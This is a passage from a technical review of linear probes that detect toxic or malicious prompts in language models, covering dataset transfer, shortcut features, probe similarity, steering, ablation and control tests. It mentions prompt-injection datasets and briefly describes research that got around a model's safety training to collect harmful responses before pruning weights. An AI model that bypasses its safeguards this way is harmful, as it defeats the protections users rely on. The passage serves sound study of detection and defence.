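The leave-one-dataset-out test also produces a set of probes whose weights can be compared. Fomin did this with the sparse autoencoder features. He calculated each feature's "retention":

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

Here w is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4. Removing any one dataset barely changes the weight, except for one dataset whose removal lowers it to 0.4. The retention is then 0.1, because the formula takes the lowest ratio. A negative retention means leaving out some dataset reversed the weight's sign.

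Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama were shortcuts, and 22 of the 50 in Gemma. The number depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, or more often. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, and would have looked like genuine signs of an attack to anyone who checked only how often they were active. One of these six kept just 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

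A feature can have low retention and still be relevant to malice. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, where every prompt comes with the same instruction to guard a secret password. A feature that detects this instruction is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, since the instruction is harmless. But a feature that detects attempts to obtain the password would also lose weight without Mosscap if few other datasets contained such attempts. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two cases. A toxicity feature that detects threats would likewise have low retention if only one training dataset contained many threats.

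The shortcuts also explain very little of the poor transfer. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information.

### Standard remedies

Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training against a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from. The worst lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points and the best raised it by 0.7, so none came close to restoring the performance seen in cross-validation. He did only limited tuning, and a more careful search might do better.

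The least successful remedy was to remove the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

The result suggests that some directions help to identify both the dataset and the malicious prompts. By Fomin's measure, 9.2% of the probe's direction lay within those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. He interprets this as partial overlap between information about the dataset and information about safety. However, the collection itself would produce some overlap, because when most datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, anything that separates the two classes also helps to tell the datasets apart. A collection with equal shares of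 both classes in every dataset would show more clearly how the language model represents them.

### The missing measurements for toxicity

Nobody seems to have published a full set of results on how well linear probes transfer between Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. Lee and colleagues tested their probe on held-out comments from the dataset they trained it on, and Li and colleagues trained and tested their probes within ToxiGen. Any estimate of how much performance toxicity probes lose between datasets is therefore a guess from results on related concepts.

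Such a table would need 16 AUROCs for each language model, one for every combination of source and target dataset, all using the same layer and pooling method. The four probes tested on the datasets they were trained on would provide a baseline for the probes transferred to those datasets. Transfer among the first three datasets, whose labels are closely related, should be easier than transfer to ToxiGen.

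Toxicity datasets usually contain both classes, so identifying a text's dataset helps less in predicting its label than it does in Fomin's collection, but it still helps. Pooling equal numbers of texts from the eight toxicity datasets listed earlier, and scoring each text only by the toxic share of its dataset, would give an AUROC of about 0.74. Sampling the same share of toxic texts from every dataset would lower this to 0.5.

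## Whether probes from different datasets find the same direction

A transfer score measures how well a probe works on a new dataset, but not why. One way to investigate is to train a second probe on the target dataset and compare the two directions. If they are the same, both probes respond to the same features of the activations. If they differ, the model may represent toxicity in more than one way, or one of the probes may rely on a confound. However, a difference is hard to interpret because two probes trained on the same dataset can also have very different directions.

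### Cosine similarity between probes

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.03 of zero.

Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on Gemma's replies to toxic comments, each on a different sample of 500 replies. The model, layer, source of comments and labelling method were the same for all ten. Yet the average cosine similarity between pairs of probe directions was only 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33. So a similarity of 0.25 between a Civil Comments probe and a ToxiGen probe would not be evidence that the two datasets require different directions.

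The probes weren't bad ones. Even after the researchers had fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments, which changes its activations, probes trained beforehand had AUROCs of about 0.96 on its new replies. (This is from a single run with 100 test prompts.)

Differences between the samples alone can explain why the probes differ. With only 500 examples and more weights than examples, many directions separate the classes, and which one training produces depends on details of the sample. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the probes differ partly because training ended in different local minima, but that can't be right, since logistic regression with their penalty on large weights has only one minimum for a given sample.

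Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared direction and independent sampling noise. The average cosine between probes then equals the share of each probe's squared length that comes from the shared direction, which is 25% here. Each probe has a cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with the shared direction. Averaging the ten directions would raise that cosine to 0.88, because most of the noise cancels.

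Under the same assumption, one can correct a comparison between datasets for sampling noise:

corrected cosine = cos(w_A, w_B) / √(c_A · c_B)

where c_A is the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of dataset A, and c_B is the same for B. If both of these are 0.25 and the cosine between the datasets is 0.20, the corrected value is 0.8, so the underlying directions are quite similar. If the cosine between the datasets is 0.05, the corrected value is 0.2. A raw cosine between two datasets is hard to interpret without c_A and c_B.

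### Weighting by covariance

Plain cosine similarity also treats all coordinates of the activation equally. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weight on something that hardly varies has little effect on its scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations:

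cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) · √(w_B · Σw_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1:

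| Directions | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| (1, 3) and (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The first two directions look almost opposite, but their probes score texts nearly the same way because the first coordinate dominates both scores. The directions in the second pair look almost identical, but their probes' scores are only weakly correlated.

Ying and colleagues tested the weighted cosine on probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies, in Llama-3.3-70B. The datasets cover definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction, ethics, and cases where the model changes its answer to please the user. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe on one and tested it on the other. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain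 cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including one where a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so differences between probes that don't affect their scores can dominate the plain cosine.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with five kinds of artificial data. R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

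Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this nearly straight line open, but much of it follows from the definition. If the target-trained probe is the linear probe whose scores correlate best with the target labels, then the source probe's correlation with those labels is exactly the weighted cosine times the target-trained probe's correlation. For two normal clusters of equal size and spread, a correlation of r with the labels gives an AUROC of Φ(√2·r / √(1 − r²)). If r is 0.8 for the target-trained probe, the source probe's AUROC is:

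| Weighted cosine | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

These values lie almost on a straight line. The measure also works in the earlier two-feature model, in which the source probe has the direction (1, 1.6) because a confound agrees with the toxic label in 90% of source texts:

| Agreement of confound and label in the target | Target-trained direction | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | Source probe's AUROC |
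|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 10% | (1, −1.6) | −0.44 | −0.78 | 0.19 |

The weighted cosine can show whether a low plain cosine reflects a real difference in how two probes score texts. It can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that dataset, and anyone with the labels to train one can measure the source probe's AUROC there directly. A high value also doesn't show that both probes detect toxicity, since two probes that detect swearing would also produce a high value.

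### Poor transfer despite a direction that works on both

Probes trained on two different datasets can score texts differently even when a third direction would work for both datasets. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers the model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them.

Two features are enough to reproduce this. If the toxic texts in one dataset are threats, which raise only the first feature, and those in another are insults, which raise only the second, the two probes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0 and neither probe works on the other dataset, but a probe with direction (1, 1) detects both kinds of abuse. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general truth direction could also be a combination of specialized ones.

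Ying and colleagues also found directions that work on only one dataset. To remove what the datasets had in common, they trained a probe on all of them, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. Probes then trained on a single dataset were still accurate on that dataset but close to chance on the others. They conclude that both general and specialized truth directions exist, and suggest that the same may be true of toxicity.

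### Insults, obscenity and threats in the Jigsaw comments

Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained a separate direction for each of several kinds of toxicity. They used GPT-2 Large and the comments from Jigsaw's public competition, which have labels for insults, obscenity, threats and identity hate. They put the 5,707 toxic comments with none of these labels in a fifth category, "other". The cosine similarities between the five directions averaged 0.36:

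| | Identity hate | Obscene | Threat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Identity hate | | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Obscene | | | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Threat | | | | 0.15 |

All ten similarities are well above what random directions would give, which fits a shared component with some variation between categories. But the labels and sample sizes could produce much of this pattern. A comment can have several labels, and there are 18,209 labels in the four named categories but only 15,294 toxic comments. Many insults are therefore also obscene, which makes those two directions more similar. The threat direction is the least similar to the others, but it is probably also the noisiest, because there are only 478 threats, compared with 7,877 insults. The sampling correction described above would help, but it requires similarities between probes trained on separate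 samples of each category.

Cho and colleagues then retrained the directions with a penalty for similarity between them. The average cosine fell from 0.36 to 0.25, and the cosine between obscenity and threats fell from 0.18 to 0.01, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Because two quite different sets of directions fitted the labels about equally well, it is risky to treat the angles in either set as facts about GPT-2.

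### Differences between attributes

*Aligned Probing* compares how strongly a model encodes different kinds of toxicity, and in which layers. Waldis and colleagues took about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and trained linear probes to predict each prompt's Perspective API scores for general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat. They measured the strength of the encoding by the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

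They also measured how much each attribute depends on single words. They scored each word of a prompt separately, then subtracted the whole prompt's score from the score of its worst word. Profanity and sexually explicit content depended strongly on single words, while threats and identity attacks depended more on context. The language models encoded threats less strongly than the word-based attributes. Sexually explicit content was easiest to detect in lower layers, and identity attacks slightly higher, around layer 7.

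A probe that reads a layer chosen for one kind of abuse may therefore miss another kind that it could detect at a different layer. This could cause poor transfer even if the model has a general toxicity feature. But the results don't show that the attributes have separate directions, because Waldis and colleagues compared strengths and layers, not the angles between directions. A weak signal and a strong one can lie along the same direction. Threat scores also averaged only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity, and a score that is rarely above zero may be harder to predict.

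### Harmful requests during training

Maruyama and Pace compared harm categories at different points in a model's training. For each of 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, they computed a difference-in-means direction for each of seven kinds of harmful request in the BeaverTails dataset, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations. They always used everyday instructions from Alpaca as the harmless class.

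The seven directions were related but remained distinct. The directions for violence, drug-related requests and the two crime categories were fairly similar to one another throughout training. The direction for privacy violations was the least similar to this group, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between.

This evidence is weaker than that of the published papers because it comes from an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, whose automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. The experiment also has two problems. First, the same broad pattern was present at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned much, so differences in vocabulary probably account for part of it. Second, using the same harmless class for every category makes the directions more alike. For example, if the averages of two harmful categories and the harmless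 class form an equilateral triangle, the directions from the harmless average to the two harmful ones meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though the two harmful categories are no closer to each other than to harmless text.

### Reading harm and producing it

The best evidence for a shared mechanism concerns what a model writes. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that help Llama and Qwen models comply with harmful requests. Their method has three steps:

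1. Get around the model's safety training and collect its harmful responses.
2. Multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss on those responses, which estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. A negative result means that the weight helps to produce the response.
3. Set the most helpful weights to zero, except those that also matter for ordinary instructions.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful responses and left most other abilities largely intact. The researchers also chose weights using one category of harm and tested the pruned model on another, leaving out requests that belonged to both. Removing the weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect transferred strongly between almost all pairs of categories.

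A model can recognize different harms in different ways and still use the same weights to write harmful responses, so this result may be compatible with the separate directions in Olmo. After pruning, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing the weights for refusal also left the ability to write harmful responses intact, and vice versa. The weights for these abilities were largely different.

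Most toxicity probes are applied to text that the model didn't write. If a commenter insults a model and the model answers politely, the input is toxic but the output isn't. A probe trained on comments could therefore find a different direction from one trained on a model's own replies, as Wehner and Fritz's probes were, even if the labelling rules were identical.

Waldis and colleagues measured how well a model's activations encode the toxicity of its input and of its output. Input toxicity was easier to read, with a peak correlation of 0.83 from the input's activations, compared with 0.72 for output toxicity from the output's activations. The two are entangled, because the output's activations also encoded input toxicity, with a correlation of up to 0.73. Models trained to follow instructions encoded more about input toxicity and less about output toxicity than models without this training,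 and they also wrote less toxic text.

Orgad and colleagues' finding doesn't imply that a toxicity probe should transfer, because it concerns weights that help a model write harmful answers. Transfer depends instead on whether different kinds of abuse change the activations in similar ways when the model reads them. Most of the harms they studied, such as malware, also have little to do with toxic comments.

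### Steering and ablation

An intervention changes a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. There are two common ways of doing this with a direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, or subtracts it as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2. Ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains:

steering: h′ = h + αw

ablation: h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to a length of 1. Suppose h = (4, 2) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), so that ŵ · h = 4. Subtracting 2ŵ gives (2.8, 0.4), which lowers the score to 2. Ablation gives (1.6, −1.2), which has a score of 0. Steering shifts every text's score by the same amount, so differences between toxic and harmless texts survive in that layer. Ablation gives every text the same score, which makes it the better test of whether the model uses those differences.

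Cho and colleagues used steering to compare a single toxicity direction with their five category directions on the same RealToxicityPrompts subset that Lee and colleagues used. In the second method, they chose the direction closest to the current activations at each step and subtracted it. The table gives Perspective API scores for GPT-2 Large's continuations, with each prompt assigned to the category in which it scored highest:

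| Prompt category | No steering | Single direction | Category directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

The single direction lowered the scores by 48% for obscene prompts and 47% for insults, but by only 41% for threats and 32% for identity hate. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of threats and identity attacks in the training data. They say the single direction fails on those two categories, which is too strong given these reductions.

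The category directions lowered the scores for threats, identity hate and insults by 70% to 72%. This seems to be good evidence for several toxicity features, but the four named categories were not enough to explain the improvement. When the "other" direction was left out, the overall score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 for the single direction. The score may have risen simply because there were fewer interventions, since the method makes no change when none of the directions has a positive cosine with the activations.

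The layer also affects what steering can show. Cho and colleagues trained and applied their directions at the last layer, just before the model converts the activation into next-word probabilities. Subtracting a direction there directly makes certain words less likely, whether or not the model used that direction to understand the prompt. The subtraction lowered the toxicity score from 0.415 to 0.089 at the last layer, but only to 0.356 when the same directions were applied at the first layer. The smaller drop doesn't show that toxicity is absent from early layers, because the directions were trained at the last layer.

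A direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most dataset-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general truth direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with the model's tendency to please the user.

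### Why removing one direction isn't enough

Waldis and colleagues cite amnesic probing, a 2021 method by Elazar and colleagues that tests whether a model uses the information a probe detects. The method removes that information from the activations, runs the rest of the model on the altered activations, and checks whether the predictions change. If the model uses the information, removing it should change the predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does.

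This works only if removing one direction removes the property, which it rarely does. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed a general truth direction and trained a new probe, the first five directions were perpendicular to one another, yet each was accurate on all the datasets. A model whose behavior didn't change after the first was removed could have been using the other four. In the two-feature model, removing the confounded probe's direction also left a better toxicity detector.

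Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found similar redundancy in models' behavior. They asked Qwen and Gemma models whether simple statements were true and searched for sets of perpendicular directions that could change the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, random mixtures of five such directions switched the answer every time. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27% with five. Two directions with a cosine of zero can therefore have the same effect on a model's answers. But the researchers selected the directions for switching between "Yes" and "No", so some may make one of these words more likely without representing truth.

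Training a new probe on the altered activations can show whether the ablation worked. If the probe still detects toxicity in held-out texts, the ablation was incomplete, and unchanged behaviour proves little. If it performs at chance, the linear information about toxicity is gone from that layer, although non-linear information may remain or later layers may recompute the linear information from other features.

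The opposite error is to remove too much. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe's direction can include features other than the intended concept, and removing those can also change behaviour. Waldis and colleagues' causal test is an extreme case, because they skipped whole layers of OLMo. Across layers 2 to 10, skipping a layer raised the toxicity of the output by an average of 2 points out of 100. The largest increase was 6.2, for layer 7, which encodes input toxicity strongly. They conclude that information about the input's toxicity helps the model avoid toxic output. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the output may have become more toxic because the model was generally impaired.

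### Testing a source direction on target texts

Applying the source probe's direction as an intervention while the model processes target texts could help explain a failed transfer. For example, if a Jigsaw probe has a low AUROC on ToxiGen, researchers could prompt the model to judge whether each ToxiGen text demeans or attacks someone, then compare its answers with and without the Jigsaw direction applied. This would test how the model interprets the texts rather than what it generates, which researchers could test by scoring its continuations.

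| Jigsaw judgments after ablation | ToxiGen judgments after ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model uses something along this direction for both datasets |
| Worse | Unchanged | The model uses the direction for Jigsaw but can judge ToxiGen without it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model doesn't use the direction, or other directions carry the same information |

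The first result would be the most interesting because it would suggest that the probe had found part of a shared feature, even though its scores transferred poorly. The direction might combine that feature with a confound, in which case better training data for the probe could help. Or the model itself might rely on the confound, for example by treating the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Removing a direction fitted only to group names would help distinguish these possibilities.

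The test needs several controls. Removing a random direction and checking the model's answers to unrelated questions would show whether the ablation causes general damage. Removing the direction of a ToxiGen probe would show whether the method can affect ToxiGen judgments at all. If it can't, we can't infer anything about a difference between the datasets from the second result in the table. Refitting a probe after each ablation would show how much information about toxicity remains.

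The steering experiments on GPT-2 already come close to this design. In them, directions trained on Jigsaw comments also affected the model's continuations of web text. But the results depend on extreme prompts and on Perspective API, whose definition of toxicity is similar to Jigsaw's. Repeating the experiment with ToxiGen prompts and human ratings would show whether a Jigsaw direction also affects politely worded stereotypes.

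## Tests with controlled texts

Unlike ablation, which changes the activations, the tests in this section change the texts so that swearing, topic or the name of a group no longer correlates with the toxic label. The model and the probe stay the same. Most of these tests need only the probe's scores. They can also identify the cue a probe relies on, whereas the leave-one-dataset-out test shows only that the probe fails on the held-out dataset.

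### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline, such as Wang and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifiers, learns from the same texts and labels as the probe, but without the language model's activations. Comparing the two on held-out texts shows how well wording alone predicts the labels. It is more informative to compare them on texts where the usual cues point to the wrong label.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. Their probes predicted what a request to an AI assistant calls for, rather than toxicity. Each request had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it needs an action that changes something, such as booking a flight. Random guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time. The researchers trained a linear probe for each label on 1,600 requests,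 using Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the prompt, and trained three text-only classifiers on the same requests.

| Classifier | All three labels right, main test (920 requests) | All three right, misleading requests (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B probes | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same plus short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
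| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

One misleading request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the answer requires live data, but the answer is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Choo and colleagues kept the 220 that passed this check.

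Word counts alone gave 83% accuracy on the main test, so most of the probes' 94% could come from wording. On the misleading requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22, which is good evidence that they use something the baselines miss. But the probes' own accuracy fell by 34 points, mainly because of two of the three probes. On requests designed to mislead it, the probe for actions was still 97% accurate, while the one for outside information fell from 97% to 73% and the one for processing from 97% to 67%.

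The action probe's task may have been easier because its labels depend on the literal verb. "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one. A probe that detects verbs is therefore correct by definition, much as a toxicity probe is correct to respond to "idiot".

A toxicity probe trained on Jigsaw comments could be tested on friendly swearing and politely worded contempt, where the choice of words is misleading. If the probe did no better on these texts than a classifier based on word counts, that would count against it. A tie on ordinary Jigsaw comments would be weaker evidence, because the dataset may simply be easy.

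A probe that outperforms a word-count baseline could still be using a confound that word counts capture poorly, such as the form of a sentence. If a probe only matches a sentence-embedding baseline, it may still be detecting toxicity, because an embedding model is itself a language model and may represent toxicity well.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for probes that detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Someone who reads only the texts should do no better than chance at telling seen questions from unseen ones. This standard works because whether a text was in the training data isn't a property of the text itself. It doesn't suit toxicity probes, since toxicity is a property of the text and a good enough text classifier should always detect it. A fairer baseline for toxicity would use only features that shouldn't matter, such as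 length and topic words.

It is safer to report the accuracies of both the probe and the baseline, over several splits, than to subtract one from the other and report only the difference. Braun found that this kind of correction can add noise that outweighs the bias it removes. When he re-estimated his own correction on new random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution he was testing against. Allowing for this extra variation raised the p-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

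### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined

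selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words.

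Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily at the first layer and use them to guess the tag. Choosing a layer for a toxicity probe by accuracy alone could similarly favor the one where slurs are easiest to recognize.

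*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this method, arguing that the best model for such a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, and argues that this requires less tuning of the probe. Neither criticism addresses confounds, and a confound that is easy to learn would also give a short code.

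Toxicity probes label whole texts, and few texts occur twice. If someone shuffles the labels across texts, memorizing them doesn't help on new texts, so held-out accuracy falls to chance whatever the probe's capacity. Capacity affects only how well the probe fits the training texts. A linear probe with 1,024 weights and a constant can normally fit any labelling of up to 1,025 texts without error. If a probe fits 500 shuffled labels as well as the real ones, its fit to the real ones is therefore not evidence that it detects toxicity.

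Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the label's link to the confound as well as its link to toxicity. In the two-feature model, with a confound that agrees with the label in 90% of texts, the confounded probe is 90% accurate on real labels and 50% accurate on shuffled ones. The probe that reads only toxicity is 84% accurate on real labels and 50% accurate on shuffled ones. The confounded probe has the higher selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies, at 40 points against 34. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong because a confounded probe can also have high selectivity.

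In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) trained probes on embeddings of Czech cancer patients' search queries to grade each query's medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity (how heavy its subject is, whatever its tone). All three probes passed the shuffled-label test, falling to chance when the labels were shuffled. But the topic of a query explained 81% of the variation in the topic-sensitivity scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency probes. Some connection with topic is unavoidable when the scale grades subject matter, but the researchers concluded that this probe had mostly learned to tell clinical queries from administrative ones.

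A variant of the control task does address a confound, but only one that researchers have already thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes were trained on real labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. They could still use position, so a real probe had to beat them to show that it used more than position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

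For toxicity, one could shuffle the labels separately among texts with swearing and texts without. In the two-feature model, shuffling within each value of the confound gives a control accuracy of 88.5%. This lowers the confounded probe's selectivity from 40 points to 1.5, so even on its source dataset the probe adds little to what the confound alone predicts.

### Rewritten sentences

A matched pair consists of a toxic text and a harmless one with the same topic and mostly the same wording. The probe scores both texts in each pair, and the result is the share of pairs in which the toxic text scores higher. A share near 50%, which is chance level, counts against the probe.

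The largest ready-made collection is *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter, and asked crowd workers to remove the offence and keep the meaning. Other workers then checked that the two versions meant the same and that the new one was inoffensive. This gave 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences (60%). The released version is slightly smaller, with 19,766 rewrites of 11,939 sentences according to its Hugging Face page. The workers changed only 1.36 places per sentence on average.

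The missing 40% includes the sentences that matter most for transfer to implicit toxicity. Workers could refuse to rewrite a sentence if removing the offence would change its meaning, as in a claim that everyone who runs Wikipedia is a racist. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports that only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic candidates for the German version could be rewritten.

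Logacheva and colleagues also chose the toxic sentences for ParaDetox with a classifier trained on a million Jigsaw comments, and kept only those it labelled toxic with at least 80% confidence. A probe trained on Jigsaw should classify such sentences easily. Poor results on ParaDetox would therefore be a bad sign, but good results would be almost no evidence of how the probe will do on ToxiGen.

Rewriting also changes more than the toxicity. The average ParaDetox sentence goes from 12.1 words to 10.4, so a probe that scored only length could rank most pairs correctly. Rewriting also deliberately changes the register, since *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the method to other languages, defines detoxification as paraphrasing into a neutral style. Language models can write pairs much faster, as GPT-4o did for Wang and colleagues' harmful requests, but then every rewritten text has the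 model's style, unlike the originals.

One remedy is to rewrite both sides. A worker or model paraphrases the toxic sentence into another toxic one, and also into a harmless one, so that both have been through the same process. Řeháček and colleagues used paraphrases as a yardstick in this way. They compared how far a probe's score moved when a query's grade changed with how far it moved when only the wording did:

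| Probe | Shift from a new grade, relative to a paraphrase | Pairs that moved in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 3.7 times | 94–99% |
| Psychological urgency | 6.2 times | 94–99% |
| Topic sensitivity | 1.9 times | 78% |

This test picked out the topic-sensitivity probe, which had passed the shuffled-label test. If paraphrasing an insult changed a toxicity probe's scores as much as removing it did, the probe would be responding mostly to wording.

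Language models wrote many of the training queries here, so the probes could have learned a model's style. Řeháček and colleagues told the generator to keep each query's length and register, used a different company's model to choose the evaluation queries, and had another model re-grade every rewrite without seeing the intended grade. They say these steps reduce the risk but don't rule it out.

### Swapped names and unseen topics

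Another kind of edit changes only the group that a harmless sentence mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives harmless texts an average score of −2 and toxic texts an average of 2. If "My neighbours are Dutch" scores −2.1 and "My neighbours are Muslim" scores −0.5, changing one word raises the score by 40% of the gap between the two averages. An average shift that large over many sentences would be strong evidence against the probe.

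The test sentences need to be chosen carefully, because swapping one group for another can change the correct label. "Children shouldn't be allowed to vote" matches the law in most countries, while the same sentence about women is sexist. Even if the probe passes, the result covers only the names and sentence types in the test. It doesn't show, for instance, how the probe handles a name in the middle of an argument about immigration.

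Topic is harder to swap, but researchers can split the data by topic. Řeháček and colleagues grouped 79,658 queries into topic clusters and put each cluster entirely into training, validation or evaluation. If the same were done with Jigsaw comments and a probe did much worse on the unseen topics than on a random split, it would have been relying on the topics it was trained on.

A probe can still pass by using a feature that isn't limited to one cluster. The difference between clinical and administrative queries occurs in every cluster, so separating the clusters doesn't remove it. Swearing is an even clearer example, since it occurs in comments on every subject. Training on pairs with the same topic should remove the clinical-administrative difference. The researchers had such a pair for 79% of the most urgent medical queries and 54% of the most urgent psychological ones, but for none of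 the most sensitive topics.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) collects many of these contrasts in one test suite. The researchers first reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate. From 59 candidate abilities they chose 29 to test, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Every harmless sentence differs slightly from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates, which the researchers filled in with each of seven groups.

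Five annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences. Röttger and colleagues dropped any sentence on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with every other sentence from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful.

They tested two commercial systems and two copies of BERT, which they had retrained on the offensive-language Twitter dataset and on Founta. Here is the accuracy of three of the four on some of the tests:

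| Sentences | Intended label | Number | BERT, offensive-language data | BERT, Founta | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike of a group | Hateful | 140 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Implicit contempt for a group | Hateful | 140 | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Not hateful | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
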